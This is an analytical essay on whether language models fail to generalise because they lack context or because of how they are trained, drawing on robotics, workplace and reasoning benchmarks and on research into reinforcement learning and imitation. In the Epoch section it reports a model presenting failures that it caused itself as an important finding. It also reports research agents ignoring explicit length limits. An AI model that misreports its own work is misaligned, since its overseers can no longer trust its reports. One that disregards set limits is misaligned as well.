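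Other explanations fit equally well. An empty gripper and a full one differ in only a small part of the picture, so a training loss that counts the whole picture may give the difference little weight. Or the model may lack context, because a grasp can depend on a few millimetres that one photograph doesn't show. Duan and colleagues did not retrain a model with more failures or with another loss, so their benchmark shows that the error occurs but not what causes it.

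Another robotics result points to the range of actions in the data as a source of failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested models on recorded commands and on counterfactual ones, which differ from what the robot did in the recording. Before its final stage of training, the paper's own model scored higher on recorded commands than four earlier models. On counterfactual commands, 31.9% of its videos had defects in the objects and 48.1% had defects in the interaction. The corresponding figures for GE-Sim 2.0 were only 3.8% and 7.5%, though it had scored almost the same on recorded commands (72.4 against 72.8). Accuracy on recorded commands was thus a poor predictor of accuracy on counterfactual ones, much as accuracy on familiar routes was a poor predictor for the taxi networks that had seen only shortest routes. The final stage used reinforcement learning with counterfactual commands, and in the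 paper's examples it stopped objects from vanishing or appearing twice. Because that stage introduced both new situations and a new objective, it is unclear which helped.

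## Does supplying the missing context at the time of use remove the failures?

A developer can give a model a new fact by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a document that states the fact. This changes the model's weights. A user can instead paste the document into the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. If language models are narrow only because they lack context, pasting in the document should be enough to remove the failures.

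Write W for the weights, D for the document and Q for a question about it. A model with the document in its prompt answers according to

p_W(answer | D, Q)

Fine-tuning first moves the weights to new values W′ that make D more probable. The model then answers without the document:

p_W′(answer | Q)

When a document is in the prompt, the model processes it through attention, the part of a transformer that lets the calculation at each token use the tokens before it. If the question is "Who is Mary's child?", the calculation at "Mary" can use the sentence "Tom's parent is Mary" from earlier in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the same document happens before anyone has asked the question, and it directly trains the model only to predict Mary from Tom, which is how the reversal curse arises.

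A model acquires this ability through ordinary training, without anyone programming it in, because later parts of a text depend on earlier ones. For example, a model will predict chapter nine of a novel better if it can use the fact that a character lost an arm in chapter one. What a model learns from the context of a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software saves it. That software, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, builds the prompts, runs the tools and tracks the state of the task, so it largely determines which context the model gets.

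### Facts that a model has read but can't use

In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared giving models information in the prompt with fine-tuning them on the same information. They invented the facts so that the models could not already know them. The questions required small inferences, such as reversing a relation or combining two statements. If a document says, to make up an example, that gruffs are louder than plims, a reader can infer that plims are quieter than gruffs.

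Overall, the models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from information in the prompt than from information learned through fine-tuning. There were exceptions, and fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a fact that was part of a larger structure of related knowledge.

The team then put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write out inferences from them, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the enlarged data generalised better, even though the documents already implied the added inferences.

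Later that year, Lampinen and a partly different group connected such failures to latent learning, a term from experiments on rats. Rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward quickly found food once it was placed there, so they must have learned the layout before they had a use for it. Networks that store what they learn in their weights are poor at this. They learn what the current task rewards and often can't use the rest of the experience in a later task. The group found this weakness in language tasks and in navigation agents. The systems did better on many of the tests when a retrieval mechanism put the relevant earlier experience back into the context.

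The retrieval mechanism was an oracle, meaning the experimenters made sure it fetched the right material. A real search can miss relevant material. Searching for "Mary" finds the sentence about Tom's parent, but the answer to which suppliers a flood will affect may depend on a delivery address in a file that never mentions floods. The experimenters also found that a system had to learn to use earlier information within a single training example before it could use facts from retrieved examples, so the ability to use context also depends on the training data.

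These results support the second half of the optimistic claim and undermine the first. Adding a paragraph to the prompt made a failing model succeed without any change to its weights. But the same paragraph had been in the fine-tuning data, where it implied the answer just as clearly, and the model trained on it couldn't give that answer. A model that generalised as far as its data allow would not need to see its training data again. It is also a stretch to call the paragraph "missing context", because it was missing only from the prompt.

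A defender might attribute the failures to overly uniform fine-tuning data. In *Rich data drive generalization*, Lampinen argues that variety in the training data improves generalisation even when it seems unrelated to the test. In one example, some agents learned to classify things by moving around a three-dimensional environment, while others learned the same tasks from flat pictures of it. The first group handled new combinations of words much better. Both groups had linked words to what they saw, so the presence or absence of grounding can't explain the difference.

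A fine-tuning set that states each fact only once has about as little variety as possible, and facts that appear on the web in many forms may well be easier for a model to use. But a careful reader needs to see the sentence about gruffs only once to use what it says.

### Robots that run on prompts and code

Controlling a body is a hard test for the second half of the claim, because people mostly learn it by doing it. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* explains that each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task to work out a strategy and save instructions for later. The scored attempts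 used scenes with different layouts and lighting.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It did very well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor, and all nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. This is substantial progress for general-purpose models given a camera, some practice and their own notes.

Most of the failures involved the robot's hands. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once even though the researchers had told them it was fragile, so more information of that kind would not have prevented the breakage.

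The models also received more than context, because the balance controller is a skill that someone else had built. Anthropic tested its models on several robots and reported in July 2026 that they mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller or use simple orientation tools. A pretrained controller stores its skill in its own weights, so when such a system works, we can't credit the prompt with supplying everything the language model lacked.

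Sometimes a model fails because of the controls it is given rather than a lack of information or skill. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which an Astra model used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands in a single response, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. The researchers hadn't retrained the model or told it anything new about bottles. Ten attempts are few, but the result is a reason not to assume that a low score on a robot test means the model lacks a concept.

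Models do worse on whole jobs. Robots' Last Exam, published at the end of November 2026, tested nine models on 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one when they could direct free-moving grippers and a movable camera. No model completed any workflow when it had to control a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary mechanical limits. Claude Fable 5.2 did complete 46 of 80 single steps when the scene was already set up for each one.

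Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports more informative results from RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models were better at precision but couldn't handle changes in what a task meant. Each kind of model was good at what its training had presumably covered. A prompt can tell a model which tile goes first, but it is hard to think of one that would teach it how to line up a tube.

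Some models can improve within a single conversation. Chip.pl's *Modele językowe dostały do prowadzenia prawdziwy samochód* (2026) describes DrivingBench, an experiment in which four models steered a real car very slowly along a cone-marked course of about 130 metres, with a person ready to brake. After each run, a model could review its mistakes and try again. GPT-6 Astra failed on its first attempt but completed the course on its second, in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 improved but never finished. GPT-5.6 Sol covered about 6% of the course in three attempts, and Grok 4.6 never got past about 11%.

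One complete run on one course could be partly luck. But all four models had the chance to learn from their mistakes, and this helped some much more than others, so how much a model benefits from its context depends on its weights.

### Three examples against thousands

The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes a test of how well language models predict the results of actions in a simulated household. Researchers from the Southern University of Science and Technology, Microsoft Research, Princeton and elsewhere used ALFWorld, a text-only environment where an agent does chores such as cooling a cup and putting it in a coffee machine. The models had to predict what the environment would report after each action. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three examples in its prompt, was right 77% of the time. Two much smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion weights,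 were right more than 99% of the time after fine-tuning on recorded interactions.

The gap matters more than it may seem because a chore takes many steps. If errors were independent, a model that is right 77% of the time on each step would get ten steps in a row right only 7% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time would do so 90% of the time.

This comparison can't establish that some knowledge has to go into the weights, because the small models had learned from thousands of times as much evidence as the prompted model. Their accuracy in the household environment kept rising until the fine-tuning data contained around 20,000 recorded attempts, whereas the prompted model had three examples, which can't reveal every rule of a simulator. The prompted model may have lacked information, as the optimistic claim supposes, and a complete list of the rules might have brought it most of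 the way to the small models' accuracy. When Lampinen and colleagues supplied the same information through prompting and through fine-tuning, prompting usually worked better.

The study does show how much information "context" can include. Someone who has to supply 20,000 recorded attempts is assembling a training set rather than explaining a task.

The same researchers also had models simulate a shopping website, where missing context explains the failure much better. Agents planned their purchases inside the simulation, and the researchers checked whether the plans worked on the real site. On average, the plans' success rate was about 70% of the rate agents achieved by using the site directly. When the researchers started each simulation with real observations from the site, the figure rose to nearly 100%. This makes sense because a model can learn from training how shops work in general,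 but not what a particular shop has in stock.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Some failures occur even when a model already has the relevant information. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues used the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it in ways that no person who understood the explanation would. For example, a model may explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, and then complete a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme.

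The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, the failure rate was 55% for recognising examples and 40% each for writing and editing them. The 55% is on a scale where guessing counts as 100%, so the models answered wrongly a little more than a quarter of the time. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

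According to the study's argument, we accept a few good exam answers as proof that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways and examiners have chosen questions that catch them. If a model misunderstands concepts in other ways, the same answers are much weaker evidence that it understands.

A user's first remedy would be to explain the concept, but these models could already explain it themselves, which is awkward for the claim about context. According to the work on latent learning, a fact in the weights is often harder to use than the same fact in the prompt, so a definition that the model can recite might still help when it is placed next to the question. But documentation in the prompt did little to help models write Brainfuck. The rhyme example also has a more mundane explanation, because a model reads tokens rather than sounds,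 and a better definition of "rhyme" doesn't change that.

### As much context as a new employee

To test whether models fail because they lack context, we should give them real work with a proper briefing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did this with tasks from its own work. For the round published in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task with no human help.

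Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the results Epoch published in November for newer models. Again, none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. If the tasks and the briefing were much the same as in October, the rise in the best score from 65% to 82% came from better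 models, not more context.

A defender of the claim could fairly object that Epoch briefed the models as if they were newcomers but graded them by the standard for established staff. A newcomer can ask a colleague what the chart is for, gets comments on a first draft, and after a few months knows a great deal that was never in the briefing. The models may have lost some points only because they lacked that help and experience.

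Other mistakes are hard to explain by missing context. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. It had chosen the limit itself and needed no inside knowledge of Epoch to catch the mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a chart too crowded to read, while a designer at Epoch produced a simple one.

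Giving a model all the context creates a different problem, which is finding and combining the relevant details. AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, sets tasks from projects lasting several weeks and supplies thousands of source files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. This standard is severe, since a model that meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time would meet all 20 in only 12% of cases. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. The stronger models satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several files.

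These models had all the context, but nobody had picked out the files that mattered. One could therefore still attribute the failures to missing context, but picking out those files is a large part of the job.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had the criticism they needed but didn't act on it. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both attempts. The agents had used AI tools to review their own drafts, and those reviews identified many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit length limits and stopped with more than half of their budget for AI services unspent.

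Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents had access to the reviews, the length limits and the state of the budget, so a longer briefing probably wouldn't have helped. They lacked the judgement to drop an unpromising direction and start again.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Users can supply only the context they can express. Oderinwale, in *Automation’s appetite for human traces*, argues that much expertise is so habitual that experts struggle to put it into words. Organisations tend to document work after the fact and incompletely. Asking the experts doesn't solve the problem, since they reconstruct their reasons and leave out much of the judgement involved. So there is a limit to how much a longer prompt can help.

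Companies have started to look for this knowledge in the software where people do their work. Oderinwale identifies two difficulties. A record of every keystroke is mostly noise, while a summary may leave out what mattered. And a record of what someone did doesn't show why they did it. Suppose a designer deletes a label from a chart. The log shows the deletion but not whether the label was wrong, redundant or ugly, and a model that guesses the wrong reason will delete the wrong labels next time. Actions, like utterances, reveal only so much without their context.

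People pass on unwritten knowledge mostly by showing examples and correcting attempts. An apprentice designer looks at fifty finished charts and gradually sees what they have in common, even if nobody can state the rule. Epoch's models had the examples too. When a model can't pick up a style from examples that would be enough for a person, the context still contains the knowledge, even if it's unwritten.

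Andrew Ng's letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes the same problem from the developers' side. Ng writes that a model trained on the public web still struggles to adopt certain styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably. Once researchers have data for a new domain, they clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase what is left.

Paraphrasing adds no facts about the domain, so it would help little if a model could make full use of a text after training on it once. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that it helps because knowledge stored in the weights in one form may be available only in that form.

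Ng's account doesn't prove that prompts are insufficient. Laboratories may put a field's knowledge into the weights only because processing its manuals with every question is expensive. Ng suggests that people may generalise more widely than models because they keep learning from feedback or represent what they see and hear better, and also because of mechanisms that nobody understands yet.

Feedback would matter a lot in a job like the ones at Epoch. An employee whose first twenty charts come back with corrections draws the twenty-first differently, without rereading the corrections. A model with fixed weights needs the corrections in its prompt every time, and can use them only as well as it was trained to use a prompt.

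## Does learning from the results of actions supply what text prediction lacks?

An employee learns from how colleagues react to a chart, and a model can learn similarly if its developers use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the objective and the data at the same time, so any improvement is hard to attribute to either one.

Suppose a model gives answer y to problem x with probability p(y|x), and a grader gives a reward R(y) of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training tries to raise the average reward, and in its basic form it changes the weights in the direction

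∇J = Σ p(y|x) × R(y) × ∇ log p(y|x)

The last factor, ∇ log p(y|x), is the same change that next-token training would make if y were a text in the corpus. With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula therefore describes next-token training on the model's own right answers, with new answers sampled as the model changes. The data are new because no person wrote the answers, and so is the objective, because wrong answers add nothing to the update. (Practical versions also make wrong answers less likely.) If the model never gets a problem right, every term in the sum is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

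### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people has nearly reached its limit in mathematics, programming and science, because new theorems and discoveries aren't in what people have already written. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof-checking program. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

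They also want "grounded rewards", which measure what an action led to instead of what an expert thought of it beforehand. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. A model trained on the expert's judgement can't discover a better recipe that the expert underrates.

Silver and Sutton argue that text isn't enough by imagining a model trained on the thought of earlier ages. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and a thousand years ago in terms of God. People moved past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them. Silver and Sutton argue that a model that doesn't test its ideas against the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

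The history supports a weaker conclusion. People did need new observations to give up old theories, but somebody who reads the results of an experiment doesn't have to repeat it. Published text contains the results of many experiments, and a model could still draw conclusions from them that nobody has drawn. But, as Beren pointed out, it can't run its own experiments, and people may have had no reason to try the ones that would settle its uncertainties.

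Sutton put the case more bluntly in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Richard Sutton*). He argued that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, the model's next token is an action, but nothing in its training defines which action is right, so there is no truth to check its output against. In reinforcement learning, he said, the right action is the one that leads to reward.

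Text separates what people say from what happens less sharply than Sutton suggests, because people do write about consequences, though selectively. After "She turned the key and the engine", the next words describe a consequence. After "To start the car, she", they describe an action, and after "The engine was running because she had", they describe the action that explains a result. Zhu points out that the same next-token objective can teach all three kinds of prediction, depending on the preceding text.

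Sutton makes a better point when he says that people learn from being surprised, whereas a model whose weights are fixed after training does not. Patel replied that a model working on a mathematical problem often notices that an approach has failed and tries another. But such adjustments don't last beyond the conversation, and the driving experiment suggests that some models are much worse at making them than others.

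Sutton doesn't expect experience by itself to produce broad generalisation either. In the interview, he says that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but nothing in it favours a solution that will also work elsewhere. He thinks networks that generalise well do so because researchers kept changing the design until they did. This criticism applies equally to networks that learn from rewards, so on Sutton's account, switching from text to experience would leave the problem of inductive bias unsolved. His view of language models may also have softened. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, which introduces the company he has since co-founded to build continually learning agents, reports that he considers them roughly a quarter of intelligence.

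### Sweeping a floor with pen and paper

Spiegel observes in The Gradient that people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor or wash dishes that way. Spiegel concludes that many physical tasks can't be turned into problems of manipulating symbols.

A digital robot controller only manipulates symbols, in the form of numbers that arrive from a camera and leave for the motors. Pen and paper can't sweep a floor because they have no camera or motors, so that example doesn't show that manipulating symbols is insufficient for physical tasks. In the humanoid-robot test, language models that wrote code completed a fair number of physical tasks, although they relied on a separately built controller for balance. A more defensible claim is that what people have written down leaves out the fine detail that such tasks require.

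Spiegel suspects that language models seem to understand the world because they have turned facts about it into rules about words. For example, a model could reject "The fridge is in the apple" with a rule that lets the word "apple" go inside the word "fridge" but not the reverse. It would need such a rule for every pair of things. With 10,000 nouns, there are nearly 100 million ordered pairs, but storing a rough size for each thing takes only 10,000 numbers and is enough to decide most of the pairs. A network with limited memory therefore has some reason to learn sizes, though the Manhattan networks show that it may stop at something between pairwise rules and sizes.

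Spiegel argues that adding pictures and actions won't help much. Developers usually train a separate component for each kind of input and then join them in a shared internal space. Each component keeps its own objective, so an internal state's meaning depends on which component uses it, and those meanings may conflict. Spiegel would prefer one perceptual system for text and images, and one action system for writing, moving and handling objects.

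The experiment with the word "yellow" fits the diagnosis, since a network that could draw yellow things on request couldn't use the word in answering questions. It gives less reason for optimism about the cure, because the concept didn't carry over even though the same network performed both tasks. Spiegel doesn't compare the two designs experimentally, so it remains a guess that learning by interaction would produce concepts that work everywhere.

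### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact argument that prediction goes wrong once the predictor starts to act. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, which show the box chosen and what was in it, but not how the expert knew.

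In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model that learns this predicts the expert perfectly. When the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is, it picks one at random, as the expert seems to. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because every opened box in the recordings did, but the true probability is 1/2.

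Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box chosen. The model calculates

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

where the sum runs over both values of θ. The mistake is in P(θ | a). The expert's choice reveals where the prize is because the prize's location caused the choice. The model's own choice had no such cause and so reveals nothing. The repair is to treat the choice as an intervention, which the theory of causation writes as do(a), and to leave the belief about θ as it was:

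P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

The model may not correct itself even after finding a few frogs, as Ortega and colleagues show with a second example. Of five slot machines, the best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which is best happens to play machine 3, and then raises its belief that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best.

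| Result of playing machine 3 | Odds if the model's own choice counts as evidence | Odds if the choice counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No payout | doubled | divided by 3 |
| Payout | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |

When machine 3 fails, the odds that it is the best should fall to a third of what they were, because a failure is three times as likely if it is not the best. But the confused imitator treats its own choice of machine 3 as if an expert had made it, and an expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best. Multiplying the odds by six and by a third doubles them after each failure. Starting from 20%, the probability the imitator gives machine 3 of being the best rises to 33% after one failure, when it should drop to about 8%.

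In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds each, imitators of this kind settled on the wrong machine. One of them played machine 3 in 19 rounds, collected five payouts, and never tried the best machine. When the same model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

More recordings of the expert would not fix this flaw, even if they covered every possible sequence of plays, because the expert knew the hidden fact when making them. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model make its own choices during training and having the expert say what they would have done at each point. The loss still scores the model's prediction of the expert, as in ordinary training, but the history now contains the model's choices. Those choices carry no hidden information, so the model learns not to infer any from them. A fixed set of recordings can't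 be used this way because it doesn't show what would have happened after a choice the expert didn't make.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem for much the same reason. The model makes the choices in its training data itself, without access to the hidden fact, and learns from their real results. This is a clear advantage of learning from one's own actions, and it does not require eyes or hands.

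Supplying the missing context also removes the problem. If the model is told where the prize is, P(prize | a) and P(prize | do(a)) are equal. The failure occurs only when the model lacks a fact that the demonstrator had, which is common in text. For example, a doctor writes "The patient has pneumonia" after looking at an X-ray that isn't in the notes. A model continuing similar notes may write the same sentence as a guess, then continue as if somebody had looked at an X-ray. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, and large when it doesn't and the model can't ask.

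The same confusion may contribute to the videos that show a robot's missed grasp as a success. A human operator who can see the fruit usually closes the gripper in the right place, so in the recordings the command to close is a sign that the fruit is there. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### Learning to experiment by reading about it

Some text, such as laboratory notes, repair manuals and forum threads about broken printers, records the actions of people who didn't know the answer beforehand and tried things until they found it. In an earlier study (2023), Lampinen and colleagues investigated what a learner can get from watching such people.

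Their learners imitated an expert who faced a new system of linked variables each time. The expert first changed the variables to see which affected which, then used what it found to reach a goal. The learners never acted during training, but when they were allowed to act in a test, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data. Language models trained on next-word prediction could also pick up the strategy from a prompt containing a few worked examples with explanations.

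This is compatible with the argument about the boxes. The expert in Lampinen's experiments began each episode without knowing the hidden fact, so its early choices did not depend on that fact and a learner could safely copy them. A text predictor can therefore learn how to find things out if the text shows people doing so and the model can act afterwards. However, the environments in these experiments were small and the experts were methodical. Published accounts, by contrast, tend to report the fix that worked and omit the failed attempts.

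In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however the agent was trained. An observer can extract that model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with a probability we don't know. We offer an agent two ways to succeed. It can press a red button first and succeed if the gate then opens at most 60 times in 100 pulls, or press a blue button first and succeed if the gate opens more than 60 times. If the probability is 0.7, a competent agent presses blue, but it presses red if we raise the threshold to 80. It switches at a threshold close to 70, so we can estimate the probability from its choices, and the agent must have had that information in some form. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent gets more reliable and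 the goals involve more pulls.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully. It doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results, which can do well without a world model. So reward training, like text prediction, doesn't guarantee a world model. A model rewarded for a narrow set of tasks may learn only what those tasks require, much as the taxi network learned only what the shortest routes required. According to the theorem, the variety of long-term goals forces the agent to learn how its environment works.

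### Does reward training add abilities?

In practice, developers apply reinforcement learning to a model already trained on most of the web. Patel described a widespread view that text gives the model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it is right often enough for rewards to teach it more. The formula at the start of this section shows why it matters that the model is sometimes right. It also suggests that rewards might only make the model do more often what it could already do.

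Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models beat their base models on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given a few attempts per problem, but fell behind them when given many. Reward training had concentrated the models on solutions they could already find and made them lose some others. For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and after reward training it solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two never. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 2% and the trained one 72%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99% and the trained one 80%. Yue and colleagues also found that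 training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model did extend what it could solve.

One objection is that a model with enough attempts can be right by luck. In an American competition whose problems researchers often use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of finding the answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that base models often reach right answers through wrong reasoning, and that reward training looks better when the reasoning must also be right. But luck is a poor explanation for the programming results, because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests.

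A team at Nvidia trained a small model with rewards for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts the team gave it, which suggests that it gained new abilities. So reward training doesn't always produce the reversal that Yue and colleagues reported, which may depend on how long the training lasts and how varied the tasks are.

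A 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues helps explain how a model can learn to solve problems it never got right at first. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. Afterwards the model could also apply longer chains that it had never practised, and it could chain steps in a different task where it had learned only the single steps. Further next-token training with the same data did not produce these results.

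This is close to the control the question needs, since the problems stayed the same and the way of learning changed. The match isn't perfect, because a model in reinforcement learning keeps producing new attempts and learns from its failures too. But the result is hard to explain by missing information, because the model had already learned every operation and rewards gave it a habit of combining them.

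The distinction between sharpening an old ability and adding a new one also stops being useful for long tasks. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million billion attempts. If training raises the figure to 98% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time. In practice, training has given the model a new ability, even though the base model could already take each step.

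By 2026, models were solving problems far harder than any in these experiments, including some that no person had solved. Nobody has reported how many attempts a base model would need to solve one of them, so the strict question that Yue and colleagues asked remains open for such problems, though the number of attempts would probably be too large to matter.

### An invention without a body

If rewards only recombine what people already know, AI should be able to finish other people's ideas but not have a fundamentally new one. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues this in the position paper "LLMs can't jump", which The Decoder summarises in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from given rules, induction is finding patterns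 in data, and abduction is coming up with a cause that would explain something surprising.

Zahavy grants that language models are good at deduction, induction, and the easier sort of abduction, such as diagnosing a patient by picking the most likely disease from a known list. He argues that they can't invent an explanation for which language has no template yet. His example is general relativity. Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, to an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. According to Zahavy, Einstein reached his starting assumptions by imagining what a falling person would feel, which requires a body. A language model given those assumptions could probably have derived the rest.

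A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 is a good test of how far this argument applies. It settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, no fast method can guarantee even slightly better results than a standard technique does, unless P = NP, which few experts believe. One such problem is to divide a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. The standard technique always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would.

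The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reactions, including that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Such a code is a redundant way of writing down a solution, so that someone can detect cheating by checking a few places. Earlier researchers had relied on codes such as the long code and the short code, but Moshkovitz said this was neither. She described it as a recursive construction and compared reading it to learning from aliens. She also thought there might still be a proof using a more natural, known code.

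The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that one internal model produced this proof and hundreds of other results, mostly from a single prompt. Each solution took three hours of computing on average. The model tried about 4,000 problems and its results fell into 372 groups, so it evidently failed on most of the problems.

The new code counts against a broad reading of Zahavy's argument, under which only something with bodily experience can produce an idea that has no precedent in language. The model had no body, and the problem involved no physical situation to imagine, such as a bathtub or an elevator. It also had no steadily shrinking error to follow, because a proof of an open conjecture can't be 90% confirmed. It had presumably learned from rewards on problems with known answers, and what it learned carried over to a problem with no known answer.

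Zahavy could answer that the proof is deduction, which he already grants. Khot had stated the conjecture, the axioms of mathematics were fixed, and the code was a means to a given end. That answer is fair, but if deduction includes inventing strange new objects, then novelty alone doesn't require a body. The argument then has to rest on something more specific, such as choosing new assumptions about nature when the old ones still work.

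This narrower claim has not been refuted, mainly because nobody has tested it. It depends on a few famous stories about how scientists had their ideas. Einstein had never floated in a falling elevator either. He inferred what it would be like from ordinary experience, much of which people have described in words. A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1907, when Einstein had the idea about falling, and see whether it proposes that someone in a small closed room couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. Success would refute Zahavy's claim, but failure could mean only that too little text survives from before 1907.

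A second result from 2026 is weaker evidence. Anthropic's Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose. But choosing a surprising tool is a smaller step than building a new one, and Shashua runs an AI company that also works on open mathematical problems.

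None of these proofs is much evidence about physical concepts. A proof checker such as Lean, which has verified the Unique Games proof, checks whether each line follows from the lines before it. Its feedback is fast and symbolic, and everything relevant to the answer is in the file. A model could prove theorems about how rigid tubes slide into holes and still be unable to insert a real tube into a rack. The theorems hold if the tube is rigid and the friction is low, but a proof checker cannot test whether a real tube meets those conditions.

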